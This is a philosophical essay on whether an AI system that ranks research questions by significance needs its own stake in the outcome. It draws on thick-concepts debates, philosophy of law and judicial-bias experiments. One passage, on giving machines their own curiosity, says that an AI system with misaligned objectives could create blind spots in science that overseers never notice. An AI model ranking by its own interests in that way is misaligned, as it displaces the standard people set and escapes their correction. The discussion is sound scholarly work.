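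R. M. Hare rejects the fourth premise. He imagines a hard-bitten person who places no value on kindness but recognises the qualities other people call kind. If this person meets someone with very similar qualities, he can predict that others will call her kind too. Blomberg replies that Hare assumes kind people share neutral qualities, which is what McDowell denies. Blomberg also thinks the burden of proof is on Hare, because Hare makes a claim about every evaluative concept and McDowell needs only one exception. A defender of the stake answer can't shift the burden so easily, because she needs significance in particular to be an exception.

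Roberts discusses a compromise that Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka developed. On this view, to call an act tactful is to say that it is good because of certain neutral properties related to concern for others' feelings, but the word's meaning doesn't specify which ones. There may be a neutral pattern, but an observer would be very unlikely to find it without engaging with the community's evaluations. If this is right, the outsider's task is difficult but not impossible, and how difficult it is depends on the learner. A program with millions of verdicts to learn from might find a pattern that no anthropologist would.

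According to Blomberg, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy goes further, arguing that a natural creature could master even a shapeless concept, and supports this with connectionist models, networks that learn from examples without explicit rules. People also learn evaluative words from a limited number of examples. A network might acquire what they acquire, even if it is impossible to write down in neutral terms.

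McDowell's defenders could say that such a network would have picked up the community's outlook and would no longer be an outsider. That may be true, but nobody would have needed to give it a preference about how the world turns out. On this reading, the argument is a much stronger objection to lists of written rules than to systems that learn.

### Blackburn on consistency

Simon Blackburn mainly disputes the second premise. He agrees that some concepts, such as "funny", are shapeless, and he sees no reason to expect all funny things to share a neutral feature. But he denies that people need a shared feature to use a word consistently. He thinks it is enough that they worry when they react differently to two cases and can't find a difference between them. A funder who ranks diabetes research far above malaria research should reconsider if she can't say what the relevant difference is, even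 if no formula covers everything she thinks worth funding.

This rescues Blackburn's theory of value but does little to show that an outsider can carry a standard to new cases, since Blackburn accepts that an outsider couldn't master the use of some words. Roberts describes Blackburn's example of people who say "fat" with a sneer. They may choose to overlook the size of the opera singer Luciano Pavarotti because he was admirable in other ways. Their attitude therefore affects whom they call "fat", and an observer who looked only at weights and waistlines would wrongly expect them to use the word for Pavarotti. The observer could do better by finding out what else these people admire, and he could do that without sharing their contempt.

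Blackburn also seems to think that most evaluative words, including "cruel" and "courageous", do have a neutral shape, partly because such words are easier to teach. He would reject the fourth premise for significance too if significance is like courage. If it is like humour, a ranker could still use his demand for consistency by looking for pairs of questions that received different verdicts with no apparent difference between them, and asking people to explain the verdicts.

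### Williams's observer

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams says an insightful observer can anticipate the use of an evaluative word "without actually sharing the values of the people who use it". He accepts that an observer who ignores the point of the word can't do this, but he thinks it is enough to grasp that point in imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* uses the example of an anthropologist among people who call some behaviour chaste. She has to imagine accepting their sexual morality, at least long enough to work out what they would say about a new case.

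Williams's view is incompatible with the fifth premise, because someone can lack a community's values and still not be an outsider in the relevant sense. McDowell doesn't defend that premise either. He remarks in passing that there "need be no difficulty" about predicting how a community will use a word without sharing its admiration. He thinks it is impossible to do so without any attempt to make sense of the admiration. His argument therefore supports the claim that a ranker has to understand why people care about questions, but not the claim that it has to care about the answers.

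The stake answer can still use an objection from Blomberg, who asks what it means to grasp a value's point in imagination without sharing the value or having a neutral equivalent of it. An anthropologist who has never valued chastity has valued other things, and can use her experience of shame and loyalty to imagine what she lacks. A machine that had never cared about anything would have no such experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a person who doesn't accept the point of "morally good" even in imagination, and concludes that such a person would be very strange but doesn't seem impossible. A non-agentic ranker might be like that person.

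This is the best philosophical case for the stake answer, but it assumes that the understanding can come only from having concerns of one's own. People have written a great deal about why they care about health, stars and dinosaurs, and whether a system can learn enough from these descriptions is an empirical question. Even if it can't, the anthropologist's experience of shame would help her without giving her any preference about who turns out to be chaste. Similarly, a ranker might need to have cared about something, but it wouldn't need to care which research succeeds.

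### Gaps that ordinary words also have

Pekka Väyrynen's *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination* offers a different explanation of why an outsider would get stuck. The descriptive meaning of an evaluative word often doesn't settle when the word applies. To be selfish, a person has to prefer her own happiness to a greater happiness for others, but the word's meaning doesn't specify how much greater. Someone about to spend £100 on shoes instead of giving it to famine relief can sensibly wonder whether this is selfish. Some philosophers infer that evaluation must fill the gap.

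Väyrynen replies that ordinary words have the same gap. Amy may be tall for a ballerina but short for a basketball player. Words that combine several dimensions leave even more open. Whether one day was more painful than another can depend on how we weigh the pain's intensity against its duration, and the meaning of "painful" doesn't determine how to weigh them.

"Significant" is also a matter of degree and has several dimensions. Suppose question A scores 9 out of 10 for practical need and 2 for curiosity, while question B scores 3 and 8. If practical need has weight w and curiosity has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

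A = 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w

B = 3w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 5w

A ranks first whenever the weight w is above one half. A health charity might use a weight of 0.8, which puts A first by 7.6 to 4. An observatory might use 0.2, which puts B first by 7 to 3.4. An observer who saw rankings from both, without knowing which came from where, would find them baffling. So would an experienced scientist, because neither would know the weight, which the charity or the observatory could supply.

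Väyrynen therefore rejects the usual support for the fourth premise. A gap in a word's descriptive meaning doesn't show that only an evaluative outlook could fill it. The third and fourth premises also both concern whether an observer could learn everything a word applies to. He doubts that this question makes sense, because which things count as generous depends on the context. He allows that evaluation sometimes fills the gap but argues that it doesn't have to. Psychologists studying selfishness, for example, could choose a working threshold without being guided by whether selfishness is good or bad.

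This explanation suggests a ranker could succeed as long as people can list the dimensions, but in a novel case they may not be able to. In Brown's example of early chaos theory, the people who found it exciting may have come to think that the limits of prediction were worth understanding for their own sake, a reason that an older list might well have left out. If so, no set of weights on the old list would have counted that reason. The ranker would need to tell which additions people would accept on reflection, and Väyrynen's account doesn't explain how.

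### Does relevance require caring?

A system has to notice considerations before it can weigh them. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computers would fail at noticing them. In his example, someone betting on a horse usually needs only a few facts, such as the horse's age, its past performance and who is riding it. Occasionally a different fact decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. Nobody could list all such facts in advance, but a human bettor who hears one can see that it matters. Dreyfus thought people can do this because their bodies and needs organise a situation for them before they reason about it.

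This claim has held up poorly as a prediction about computers. A current language model given the horse's allergy and the state of the racecourse can usually explain why the allergy might matter, although it has no body and no stake in the race. Dreyfus could reply that the model learned what is relevant from the writing of people who did have needs. That is probably true, but what it learned is enough for ranking questions if it extends to new ones.

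Dreyfus's argument also doesn't show that recognising what matters requires a stake in the result. A tipster who isn't allowed to bet can recognise the importance of the allergy as well as a gambler can. If he is right, the tipster can do so because she has needs of some kind, which would still be a problem for a system that has none.

John Haugeland, a philosopher Dreyfus influenced, ended his 1979 paper "Understanding Natural Language" by remarking that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". He argued that nobody can understand a story about guilt or folly without caring about who they are themselves, which amounts to requiring a stake in one's own life. This requirement is somewhat plausible for questions that matter because of what grief or shame is like. It is much less plausible for questions about malaria, whose importance a ranker can largely judge by knowing that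 people want their children to live.

In a later essay, "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998), Haugeland asks for something closer to a commitment to the standard. Chess players insist that moves be legal, and scientists who get a result that their theory rules out look for a mistake. If they keep failing to find one, they may have to give up the theory. An arbiter can insist on legal moves without caring who wins. But Haugeland would probably not accept an error-checking routine as enough, because he thinks of this commitment as a way of living that a person takes responsibility for.

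Brian Cantwell Smith builds on Haugeland's work in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). Reckoning is calculation, in which he includes modern machine learning, and computers do it extremely well. Judgment is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". A system with judgment would care about the difference between its representations and the world. Suppose a ranker's records show hardly any malaria in a district because the only clinic there has closed. A system that only reckons would move the district's questions down the list. A system with judgment would be troubled by the missing data and try to find out what had happened.

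Smith's word "dispassionate" counts against the stake answer, since someone with a favourite outcome isn't dispassionate. His distinction supports a demanding form of the commitment answer, but it is less clear that this form is necessary. If a system reliably detected gaps in its records and corrected its ranking, it is hard to see what further error it would make by not caring about the gaps.

McDowell's earlier paper "Virtue and Reason" (1979) may help to explain what such a commitment involves. McDowell describes a kind person as reliably sensitive to what situations require, and he counts what she recognizes through this sensitivity as knowledge. She acts because the situation calls for it, whereas a lioness defending her cubs acts from instinct. A ranker would be more like the lioness if it put a question first because similar questions usually came first in its data, and more like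 the kind person if it did so because the standard required it and changed the order when it found a mistake. In neither case would it need to wish for a particular research finding.

### Giving a machine its own curiosity

Someone who still thinks that ranking requires interests could try to build them into the system. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, propose a research programme for this. Mario Krenn's programs design physics experiments, and Heather Champion is a philosopher of science. They want to define curiosity, surprise and interest as goals that a machine can compute, in terms that don't depend on being human.

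Simple versions of curiosity already exist. Some game-playing programs receive a reward for taking actions whose consequences they can't yet predict well, and they learn to play many computer games without using the score. Such a program has a stake in what happens, because it favours outcomes it can't predict well, but that stake has little to do with what people want. Yuri Burda and colleagues, who tested these programs on a large scale, also put one in a maze with a television that changed channels at random. Its progress slowed drastically, because the next channel was always hard to predict.

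Krenn and Champion discuss two measures of surprise that handle the television differently. Shannon's surprisal measures how unlikely an observation was. If the television shows one of eight pictures at random, each picture has a surprisal of log<sub>2</sub> 8 = 3 bits. Bayesian surprise measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. If she starts with probability p(h) for each hypothesis h and ends with q(h), it is:

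Bayesian surprise = Σ<sub>h</sub> q(h) log<sub>2</sub> [q(h) / p(h)]

If a viewer already knows that the television's pictures are random, seeing one doesn't change her beliefs about how the television works, so the Bayesian surprise is zero. This makes Bayesian surprise a better target for a curious machine. But its average over the possible answers to a question is the information gain from the Scientist AI proposal, and information gain doesn't measure significance.

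Interest may be harder to define without reference to people. On a standard account in psychology, people find something interesting when it is new and complex but they feel able to understand it. Anyone adapting this definition for machines has to specify who should be able to understand it. Krenn and two colleagues used AI to design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing ones. After half a year of analysis, they still didn't understand the overall idea behind the new designs. A machine that did understand might be fascinated by questions that no human could follow, and bored by the ones children ask about *Tyrannosaurus*. If it ranked questions by its own interest, it would be replacing human curiosity, which is one of Kitcher's two sources of significance.

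Krenn and Champion also describe a case in which the machine's measure was subordinate to a human one. In 2013, a team at IBM built Chef Watson, a program that invented recipes. It scored each recipe for novelty, using Bayesian surprise, and for pleasantness, using human ratings and the chemistry of flavours. The novelty score would make sense for any creature that eats, but the pleasantness score depended on what people like. Without the pleasantness score, the program would have favoured untried combinations, even though people often had good reason not to try them.

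A research system could divide the work in the same way. It could use built-in curiosity to find questions in unfamiliar fields, which a search by expected value tends to neglect, and those questions could then be ranked by a human standard. The curiosity would serve that standard as long as it didn't influence the final ranking. But people can only rank the questions they see, and the machine's curiosity would affect which ones those are. Krenn and Champion want humans to keep setting the grand directions and allocating resources. They also warn that artificial scientists could leave regions of science unexplored because of hidden biases or misaligned objectives. Giving the machine interests of its own could create such a blind spot, and people might not notice it because they would never see the missing questions.

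### What a test would look like

If McDowell's fourth premise is true of significance, a learner that works only from past verdicts and neutral descriptions should do well on questions similar to those people have already judged, because it can copy the verdict on the nearest one. It should do badly on novel questions, where the nearest verdict is a poor guide.

Suppose such a learner agrees with experienced scientists on 85 percent of familiar questions and 60 percent of novel ones. The drop alone would prove little, because most learners do worse on cases unlike their examples, even with neutral concepts. A program that has only seen cats, dogs and birds may classify a platypus as a bird. Scientists also disagree more about new fields, so there may be less of a standard to learn.

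A fair test therefore needs to measure how often the scientists agree with each other on the same novel questions, and how much the learner's accuracy drops on a neutral task of similar difficulty. If the scientists still agreed 80 percent of the time, and the learner lost only 5 points on the neutral task, a missing outlook could plausibly explain the rest of its drop on the novel questions. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand which questions count as novel, for example by date or field. Otherwise, they might call a question novel because the learner got it wrong.

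They could then vary what the learner receives. If Väyrynen's explanation is correct, telling the learner which dimensions the scientists use and how they weigh them should remove most of the gap. If Williams is right, explaining why people cared about the earlier questions should help more. A gap that remained after both would be some evidence for the fifth premise, that a system without a stake is an outsider. But the gap could also remain because the learner is too weak or makes no effort to correct its errors.

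If a language model applied the standard correctly to new cases, McDowell's defenders could say that it had absorbed the human outlook from the text people have written, and so was never an outsider. This would let them keep the fourth premise, but they would have to give up the fifth, because they would be admitting that a system can acquire the outlook without having a stake in the outcome.

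## Judges and consultants: applying a standard that others set

A judge has to apply a statute even if she would have voted against it, and a consultant is supposed to recommend whatever serves the client's goals. If they apply other people's standards best without a stake in the outcome, that counts against the stake answer, although the evidence is limited because both are human beings with plenty of other interests. What they need instead of a stake also matters, and philosophers of law have debated this for more than a century.

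### Predicting the court and being the court

Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), argued that people pay lawyers to predict when the state will use its power against them. By "the law" he meant only "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He advised anyone learning the law to look at it as a bad man would, who cares nothing for right and wrong but wants to stay out of jail. To this man, a duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it. If he wore a white hat when he signed, his lawyer ignores it because it won't affect what the courts do.

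If Holmes is right, predicting a verdict and applying a standard are the same task. A system that could forecast what funders will choose would then have all the information there is about which questions are significant.

The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a judge who has to decide whether a contract is valid can't find out by predicting what the judge will say, because she is the judge. She uses the rule as a reason for her ruling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nature of Law* (2001) quotes a related objection that Hart made to John Austin, who explained law as commands backed by threats. Hart says that when someone breaks a rule, other people not only expect a hostile reaction but also think the breach justifies it.

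Suppose tenants lose 90 percent of eviction cases. A program that always predicts that the tenant will lose is right nine times out of ten without reading any case files, and a landlord might pay for its prediction before suing. But a judge who evicted a tenant because tenants usually lose would have given no reason for her ruling, and tenants with a good defence would lose their homes.

Holmes may have meant something subtler. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, warns that later generations read their own theories back into the lecture. Holmes recommended the bad man's viewpoint only for learning the law, and he did not think judges merely predict. He wrote that behind the logic of a ruling is a judgment about the relative worth of competing considerations, which the judge may make without realizing it. His account therefore fits a lawyer's work better than a judge's.

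The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a better defence of the predictive view. If people treat legal rules as reasons only because courts punish those who don't, prediction may explain the law after all. But that would explain why the bad man obeys, not how a judge decides, since nobody is likely to punish her for an honest mistake.

Hart argued that the highest court can get the law wrong even though nobody can overrule it. He compared the court to the scorer in an ordinary game, whose decision is final but who still has to apply the scoring rule and can make mistakes. In a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion", the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. Players could try to predict the scorer's decisions, but the scorer would have no standard to apply in making them.

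### Accepting a rule

Hart calls the judge's attitude the internal point of view. In *Legal Statements*, Carpentier contrasts it with two ways of observing a rule from outside. One observer notes that people in some country stop at red lights. Another notes that they accept a rule requiring this and that they criticise drivers who don't stop. A driver with the internal point of view takes the red light as a reason to stop. Officials in a legal system accept a "rule of recognition", which is a test for what counts as law, such as enactment by the legislature. They don't have to take the internal point of view towards each law separately.

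Hart thought that someone could accept a rule without approving of it morally. A judge might accept the law out of tradition, and could say without contradiction that a law is valid but deeply unjust. Her acceptance is close to a commitment to the standard, because she guides her rulings by the rule and treats departures from it as mistakes. But in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, she needn't want either one to win.

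Joseph Raz, another Oxford philosopher of law, required more of judges. He argued, as Bix reports in *What Does Law Claim?*, that a judge can accept rules imposing duties on others in good faith only for moral reasons. A person can have selfish reasons for following a rule herself, but judges tell other people what they must do. If Raz was right, a machine without moral convictions could not sincerely do a judge's job. But his argument depends on the power to impose duties, and a system that only recommends research questions imposes none. Even a judge with the moral convictions Raz requires does not need to favour any of the parties.

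### Speaking from a viewpoint one does not share

Raz also described how someone can use a standard without accepting it at all. A meat-eater warns his vegetarian friend not to eat a dish because it contains meat. He doesn't think the meat is a reason to avoid the dish, and his friend knows that. Raz calls this a detached statement, a claim about what a norm requires, made from the viewpoint of those who accept the norm but without accepting it oneself. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) also discusses Raz's example of an Orthodox Jew who knows little about rabbinical law and asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in it what he should do. The Catholic tells him, although neither thinks the Catholic accepts the answer as binding.

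Lawyers make detached statements every day. Suppose a lawyer considers a tax law wicked because it takes most from the poorest. She can still correctly tell a client that he ought to pay £80. As Carpentier explains, Raz's theory also allows her to add that the law is immoral without contradicting herself, because her statement about the law is detached and only her statement about morality is committed.

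The Catholic expert does much of what a ranker without a stake would have to do. He knows the standard and applies it for somebody else's benefit without accepting it himself. However, some philosophers doubt that his statement can be what Raz says it is. McBride quotes Luís Duarte d'Almeida's complaint that detached statements are "either pointless or uninformative". For example, the vegetarian at the dinner party already believes that he shouldn't eat meat, so the word "should" seems to add nothing to the news that the dish contains some.

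*Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* (2022) starts from how odd it is to make a moral claim while rejecting it, as in "You ought to keep your promise, but I don't accept that you ought to." Raz held that "ought" means the same in law as in morality, so he has to explain why the lawyer's statement isn't equally odd. The paper concludes that his examples only state what somebody ought to do relative to a norm, as an onlooker might state what the rules of chess require, and so are not really normative.

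McBride defends detached statements by analysing them as conditionals. One possible reading of the dinner guest's remark is:

If you intend to follow vegetarianism, you ought not to eat this dish.

McBride rejects this reading because it would let people create duties just by forming intentions. By the same logic, a man who intended to be a serial killer ought to murder several people. He therefore applies the "ought" to the whole conditional:

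You ought to make this true: if you intend to follow vegetarianism, you don't eat this dish.

One can now comply either by leaving the dish alone or by giving up vegetarianism. The would-be killer can also comply by dropping his intention, and he should, because there is a separate and weightier norm against murder.

Detached advice about research would have the same form: "You ought to ensure that, if you intend to fund diseases in proportion to the suffering they cause, you spend more on malaria." A funder could follow this by spending more on malaria or by giving up that intention, and the advice doesn't specify which.

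Raz rejected conditional readings, and these critics disagree with him about what kind of claim the Catholic friend is making. Neither side disputes that the friend can get rabbinical law right, so a ranker's usefulness doesn't depend on who is correct. If the friend is only stating what a standard requires, as the 2022 paper suggests, he is already doing what a funder would want from a ranker.

It is harder to say whether he could answer a question that no rabbi has yet considered, such as whether an observant Jew may use some new electrical device on the Sabbath. McBride allows that working out what rabbinical law requires may take difficult interpretation, which may or may not involve moral judgment. Hart and the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed about whether judges make moral judgments when they interpret the law.

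### When the rules run out

Hart's best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. It clearly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart thought that the words of a rule settle the central cases and leave others open. In an open case, existing law doesn't determine the answer, so the judge has discretion and has to choose, somewhat as a legislator would.

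Dworkin denied that judges are free to choose in this way. One of his examples is *Riggs v. Palmer*, in which Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under his will. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but in 1889 New York's highest court refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought the court had discovered what the law already required. On his theory, a judge looks for the principles that fit past decisions and also give them the best moral justification. If two sets of principles fit about equally well, she must rely on her own convictions to decide which is morally better.

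The same disagreement can arise over research. Suppose a foundation has made 40 grants. The principle "relieve as much suffering as possible" fits 36 of them, and "help the people who are worst off" fits 35. The foundation must now choose between a cure for hay fever, which would relieve mild discomfort in hundreds of millions of people, and a treatment for a crippling infection found in a few very poor villages. The first principle could well favour the hay fever cure, while the second favours the treatment. One extra matching grant is a poor reason to prefer the first principle. Hart would say that the foundation's standard doesn't settle the matter, so somebody has to choose. Dworkin would ask which principle better justifies the foundation's record as a whole.

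Hart's view is easier for a non-agentic system to work with. The system could report that the standard doesn't settle the order and return the choice to the foundation. A court can't do this because it must decide whether Elmer inherits, but a ranking can contain ties.

On Dworkin's view, the system would need convictions about what makes one justification better than another. Such convictions differ from a stake, since a judge can be convinced that nobody should profit from his own wrong and still feel sorry for Elmer. The system could take its convictions from the foundation by following the Catholic expert's example and working out which principle people with the foundation's outlook would find the better justification. That would work as long as those people would mostly agree. If they were evenly divided, the system could report the division, but it could take a side only by adding a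 conviction that the foundation hadn't supplied.

Dworkin's method would also help identify which past verdicts were mistakes, which prediction can't do. On his theory, a past decision was mistaken if the principles that best justify the others condemn it. The four grants that don't fit the first principle would be candidates. If moral argument partly determines what the law is, as Dworkin holds, an entire legal community could be wrong about its own law for a long time. Many philosophers find that hard to believe, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is easier to believe about research, where Reiss and Kitcher's malaria figures suggest that the world's funders went wrong together for decades, even by standards that many of them would have accepted.

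Dworkin also thought that every application of the law involves interpretation. Hart's followers reply that in most cases people simply understand a rule and apply it. This seems right about research too. Nobody needs a theory of justice to rank work on a malaria vaccine above a count of the letter "e" in a library's books. So even if Dworkin is right about hard cases, a system could rank many pairs of questions without settling those cases.

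### The robot Chief Justice

Legal scholars have used these theories to ask whether a machine could be a judge. Kerr and Mathen (2014), in *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, imagine that surgeons operate on the Chief Justice of the United States and discover that he is a machine. Its makers gave it ["no pre-programmed politics or agenda"] apart from the ambitions of a first-year law student, and it has written landmark rulings without anyone suspecting. Kerr and Mathen doubt that it was fit to be a judge. They think it could do everything a judge does and still not follow rules or take Hart's internal point of view, and that it could not express the moral intent that gives an oath of office its meaning. They also doubt that it could justify its decisions, because they regard justification as a moral act that only a member of the community can perform.

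Their argument gives little support to the stake answer. The robot has a stake in its own career, but they don't suggest this makes it fitter to judge, and a robot with no ambitions would raise the same doubts.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin commented on the paper at the conference where it was presented. In *John Roberts* (2014), he recalls objecting and arguing for a "canon of avoidance", under which courts try not to decide constitutional questions unless they have to. A similar approach makes sense here, because people can find out whether a machine's rankings are good without first settling whether it is really judging.

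The doubt about following rules goes back to Wittgenstein, who distinguished following a rule from merely behaving as it requires. A parrot that happened to squawk "four" after hearing "two plus two" would not be adding. But the distinction, like Smith's demand that a system care about gaps in its records, would make no difference to a funder if the ranker reliably found and corrected its mistakes.

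Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi, a legal philosopher who also opposes AI judges, rejects the requirement that a judge belong to the community. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Afrouzi points out that colonial judges ruled on communities they didn't belong to. Few people would want colonial courts back, so this example shows only that outsiders can judge. A better example comes from research, where small countries often ask foreign scientists to review grant proposals, partly because a foreigner is less likely to be the applicant's friend or rival.

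### The Martian and the syntax monster

Afrouzi's own objection applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle and can calculate, word for word, the ruling a human judge would have printed. A "syntax monster" does the same from statistical patterns in existing texts. If either replaced a judge and ruled that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, Tom might ask why. The Martian could only describe particles, and the monster could only describe patterns of letters. Neither answer would even be an attempt to justify the ruling, and Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably walk away with a chuckle. He argues that every AI system that learns from data is like the monster, because it can only predict what people would say.

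The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks that if AI judges can write persuasive legal arguments, there will be little reason to prefer human ones. Afrouzi replies that the arguments in such an opinion would have played no part in the decision, and that a bystander could just as well have made them up after the Martian had ruled.

Human judges may also write down reasons that didn't influence their decisions. Afrouzi answers that if this were true of all of them, it would discredit human courts without improving the machine. He is less confident about juries, which give no reasons for their verdicts. One of his replies is that juries settle only questions of fact, which don't need a normative basis, but he is not sure that any of them works.

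This is a good argument against a ranker that only estimates what experienced scientists would say. The system might put malaria first because scientists usually do, and still produce an excellent paragraph about the children who die of it. A text that reads like a justification is weak evidence of how its author reached the conclusion.

It is a weaker argument against AI in general, because Afrouzi's standard is easy to meet. He says that a judge who applies a rule mechanically would pass, since "there is a rule that we should do so" is at least the right kind of answer. The short program that ranked questions for the hospital and the farmers would then pass too, since it put the treatment question first because a formula applied to people's payoffs required it. A system could also use learned predictions and still pass. Afrouzi doesn't object to the monster replacing an economist who forecasts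 markets, because nobody expects a forecast to rest on normative reasons. Bengio's proposed design similarly separates prediction from evaluation, using a predictor to estimate the facts and written criteria to evaluate them.

The way a system learned also doesn't settle how it now reaches its answers. A pupil might start by guessing which sums the teacher will mark correct and end up adding. Afrouzi would resist the comparison because he thinks that an algorithm reduces to the operations of its circuits, while human reasoning doesn't reduce to events in the brain. His argument depends on this difference, which philosophers dispute. A more practical approach would be to test the system's stated reason. If a ranker's explanation for putting malaria first is the number of deaths, someone could divide that number by a thousand in its input. If malaria stayed first and the explanation stayed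 the same, the number of deaths probably wasn't the reason.

How much a proper rationale matters also depends on how people use the ranking. A funder who reads it before making up her own mind can treat it like the economist's forecast. If the ranking alone decides who gets money, an applicant who gets none is in Tom's position and can fairly ask why.

Having people review the decisions would not satisfy Afrouzi. He argues that a judge who sincerely reviewed an AI ruling would have to decide the whole case again, making the machine redundant, and that an overworked judge might simply approve whatever it had written. In research, review would not make the system redundant, because someone who reads only the top fifty of ten thousand questions saves an enormous amount of work. But she never sees the other 9,950, so she can't correct the ranking of a question that the system wrongly put near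 the bottom.

### What a consultant owes a client

A consultant works for a client who can say what they want. Holmes's bad man is a simple client, because he wants only to stay out of jail and his lawyer can take that goal as given. The lawyer needn't hope that he escapes punishment, and she would give the same advice to a better man who asked the same question.

Most clients' goals are less complete. Suppose a couple who lost their daughter to asthma set up a foundation and ask a consultant which research would prevent the most deaths among children like her. They haven't said whether they mean children in their own country or everywhere, or how to count a drug that would save few lives but spare many children frightening attacks. The consultant can suggest answers based on what the couple have told her, then ask them whether she has understood.

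She may also have to question the goal. If she discovers that most of the children die because their families can't get ordinary inhalers, she should tell the couple that research may be a poor way to save children, even though they asked only about research. McBride's analysis of detached statements fits this conversation well. The consultant's advice is that the couple ought to make it true that if they intend to save as many children as possible, they pay for inhalers. They can buy the inhalers, or they can realise that they really want someone to understand the disease that killed their daughter, and change the goal. Either response is sensible, and the consultant hasn't imposed a goal of her own.

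This takes a commitment to the couple's standard, even when they would prefer a different answer. Suppose they are fond of a laboratory that treated their daughter kindly. A consultant who mainly wants to be hired again has a reason to recommend that laboratory whatever the quality of its research. The couple might thank her, but she would be predicting whether they would like her report instead of applying their standard.

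A stake in the research causes a different problem. Suppose that, by the couple's own priorities, project A is worth 20 and project B is worth 18. The consultant's brother works on project B, and she unknowingly adds 3 to its value. She recommends B, and the couple lose 2. If B had been worth 5, the same bias would have made no difference. A small bias therefore changes the recommendation only when the options are close, which is when the couple are least likely to notice anything wrong. The loss from one such mistake is never more than 3, but a system with this bias that compared thousands of questions would keep erring in the same direction.

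The couple could try to match the consultant's interests to theirs by paying her a bonus for every project that succeeds. Suppose project C has a 90 percent chance of a result worth 10, and project D has a 30 percent chance of a result worth 100. On average, C is worth 9 to the couple and D is worth 30, but the consultant is three times as likely to earn her bonus from C. A bonus proportional to the result's worth would remove this conflict, but the couple could only write that contract if they already had the measure of worth that they hired her to work out.

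Even a sincere wish for the client to do well can distort advice. The American Medical Association advises doctors against treating their own families in most circumstances, partly because strong feelings can affect their judgment. Some advisers with no feelings about the outcome will be careless, as a defender of the stake answer could object, but a good accountant checks the figures of clients she hardly knows because she is committed to getting them right.

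### What judges and clients have that a ranker lacks

Judges have an enacted text and a rule of recognition for identifying which texts count as law. A ranker has no similar rule for deciding whether to take its standard from citation counts, surveys of patients or Kitcher's ideal discussion. Funding agencies do publish criteria, but they tend to use words like "important" and "innovative", and reviewers must largely decide for themselves what qualifies. The open cases that Hart placed at the edge of a clear rule may therefore be the usual ones in basic research.

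A ranker also has no single client. The consultant could ask the couple what they meant, and their answer would settle it. Suppose instead that a system serves three equally large groups, who rank a medical treatment, a new seed and a telescope as follows:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Treatment | Seed | Telescope |
| Farmers | Seed | Telescope | Treatment |
| Astronomers | Telescope | Treatment | Seed |

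Two of the three groups prefer the treatment to the seed, two prefer the seed to the telescope, and two prefer the telescope to the treatment. Any list the system produces will go against a majority on at least one pair, so comparing questions two at a time does not avoid the difficulties of a complete ranking. If a single client had these preferences, the consultant could point out that they were inconsistent and ask her to think again. Here each group's preferences are consistent, so none of them has a mistake to correct. Somebody has to supply a further rule for combining the rankings.

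Mistakes are also much harder to correct afterward in research. A higher court can reverse a bad ruling within a year or two, and a client can often see the results of bad advice and dismiss the consultant. If a ranker wrongly puts a question near the bottom, probably nobody will investigate it, so there will be no result to expose the mistake. Some of the people who would have benefited may not be born yet.

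This makes it hard to know when to trust a ranking. Raz tests an authority by whether people do better by following it than by working things out for themselves, as drivers may do better by obeying a speed limit than by judging every bend. A funder could apply the same test to a ranker, but she would need to know how the neglected questions would have turned out. Without that knowledge, and because publishing a ranking can make it true, research funding could come to resemble Hart's game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer says it is.

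## Experiments on whether a decider's own leanings enter the verdict

A judge's sympathy for a defendant, or lack of it, doesn't show whether the judge applied the law correctly. To find out how often feelings change the result, researchers can give judges the same case but vary a detail the law treats as irrelevant. If the verdicts change with the detail, something other than the law has influenced them. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models, relatives who choose for a patient, and paid advisers.

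### Judges and sympathetic defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. They adapted the case from a real one at an international tribunal and wrote briefs about one easily understood issue of law. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, a difference with no legal relevance. They separately varied whether the decision under appeal agreed with a weak precedent.

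The share of judges who upheld the decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and legal policy but never mentioned what the defendant was like.

If the appeal had one right answer whoever the defendant was, and equal numbers of judges read about each defendant, the 45-point gap means at least 22.5 percent of the verdicts were wrong. That minimum occurs when every judge who read about one defendant was right and 45 percent of those who read about the other were wrong. With so few judges, however, the true gap could plausibly be as small as 10 points or as large as 80. If the law left the judges free to choose, as Hart thought it does in open cases, none of the verdicts was legally wrong.

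A follow-up suggests that sympathy isn't enough to change a verdict. Spamann and Klöhn (2023), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, ran the same experiment on 91 elite US law students and got the opposite result. The students followed the precedent, with no sign that sympathy affected their decisions. They presumably felt as much pity as the judges, but their professors had been grading them on their use of precedent.

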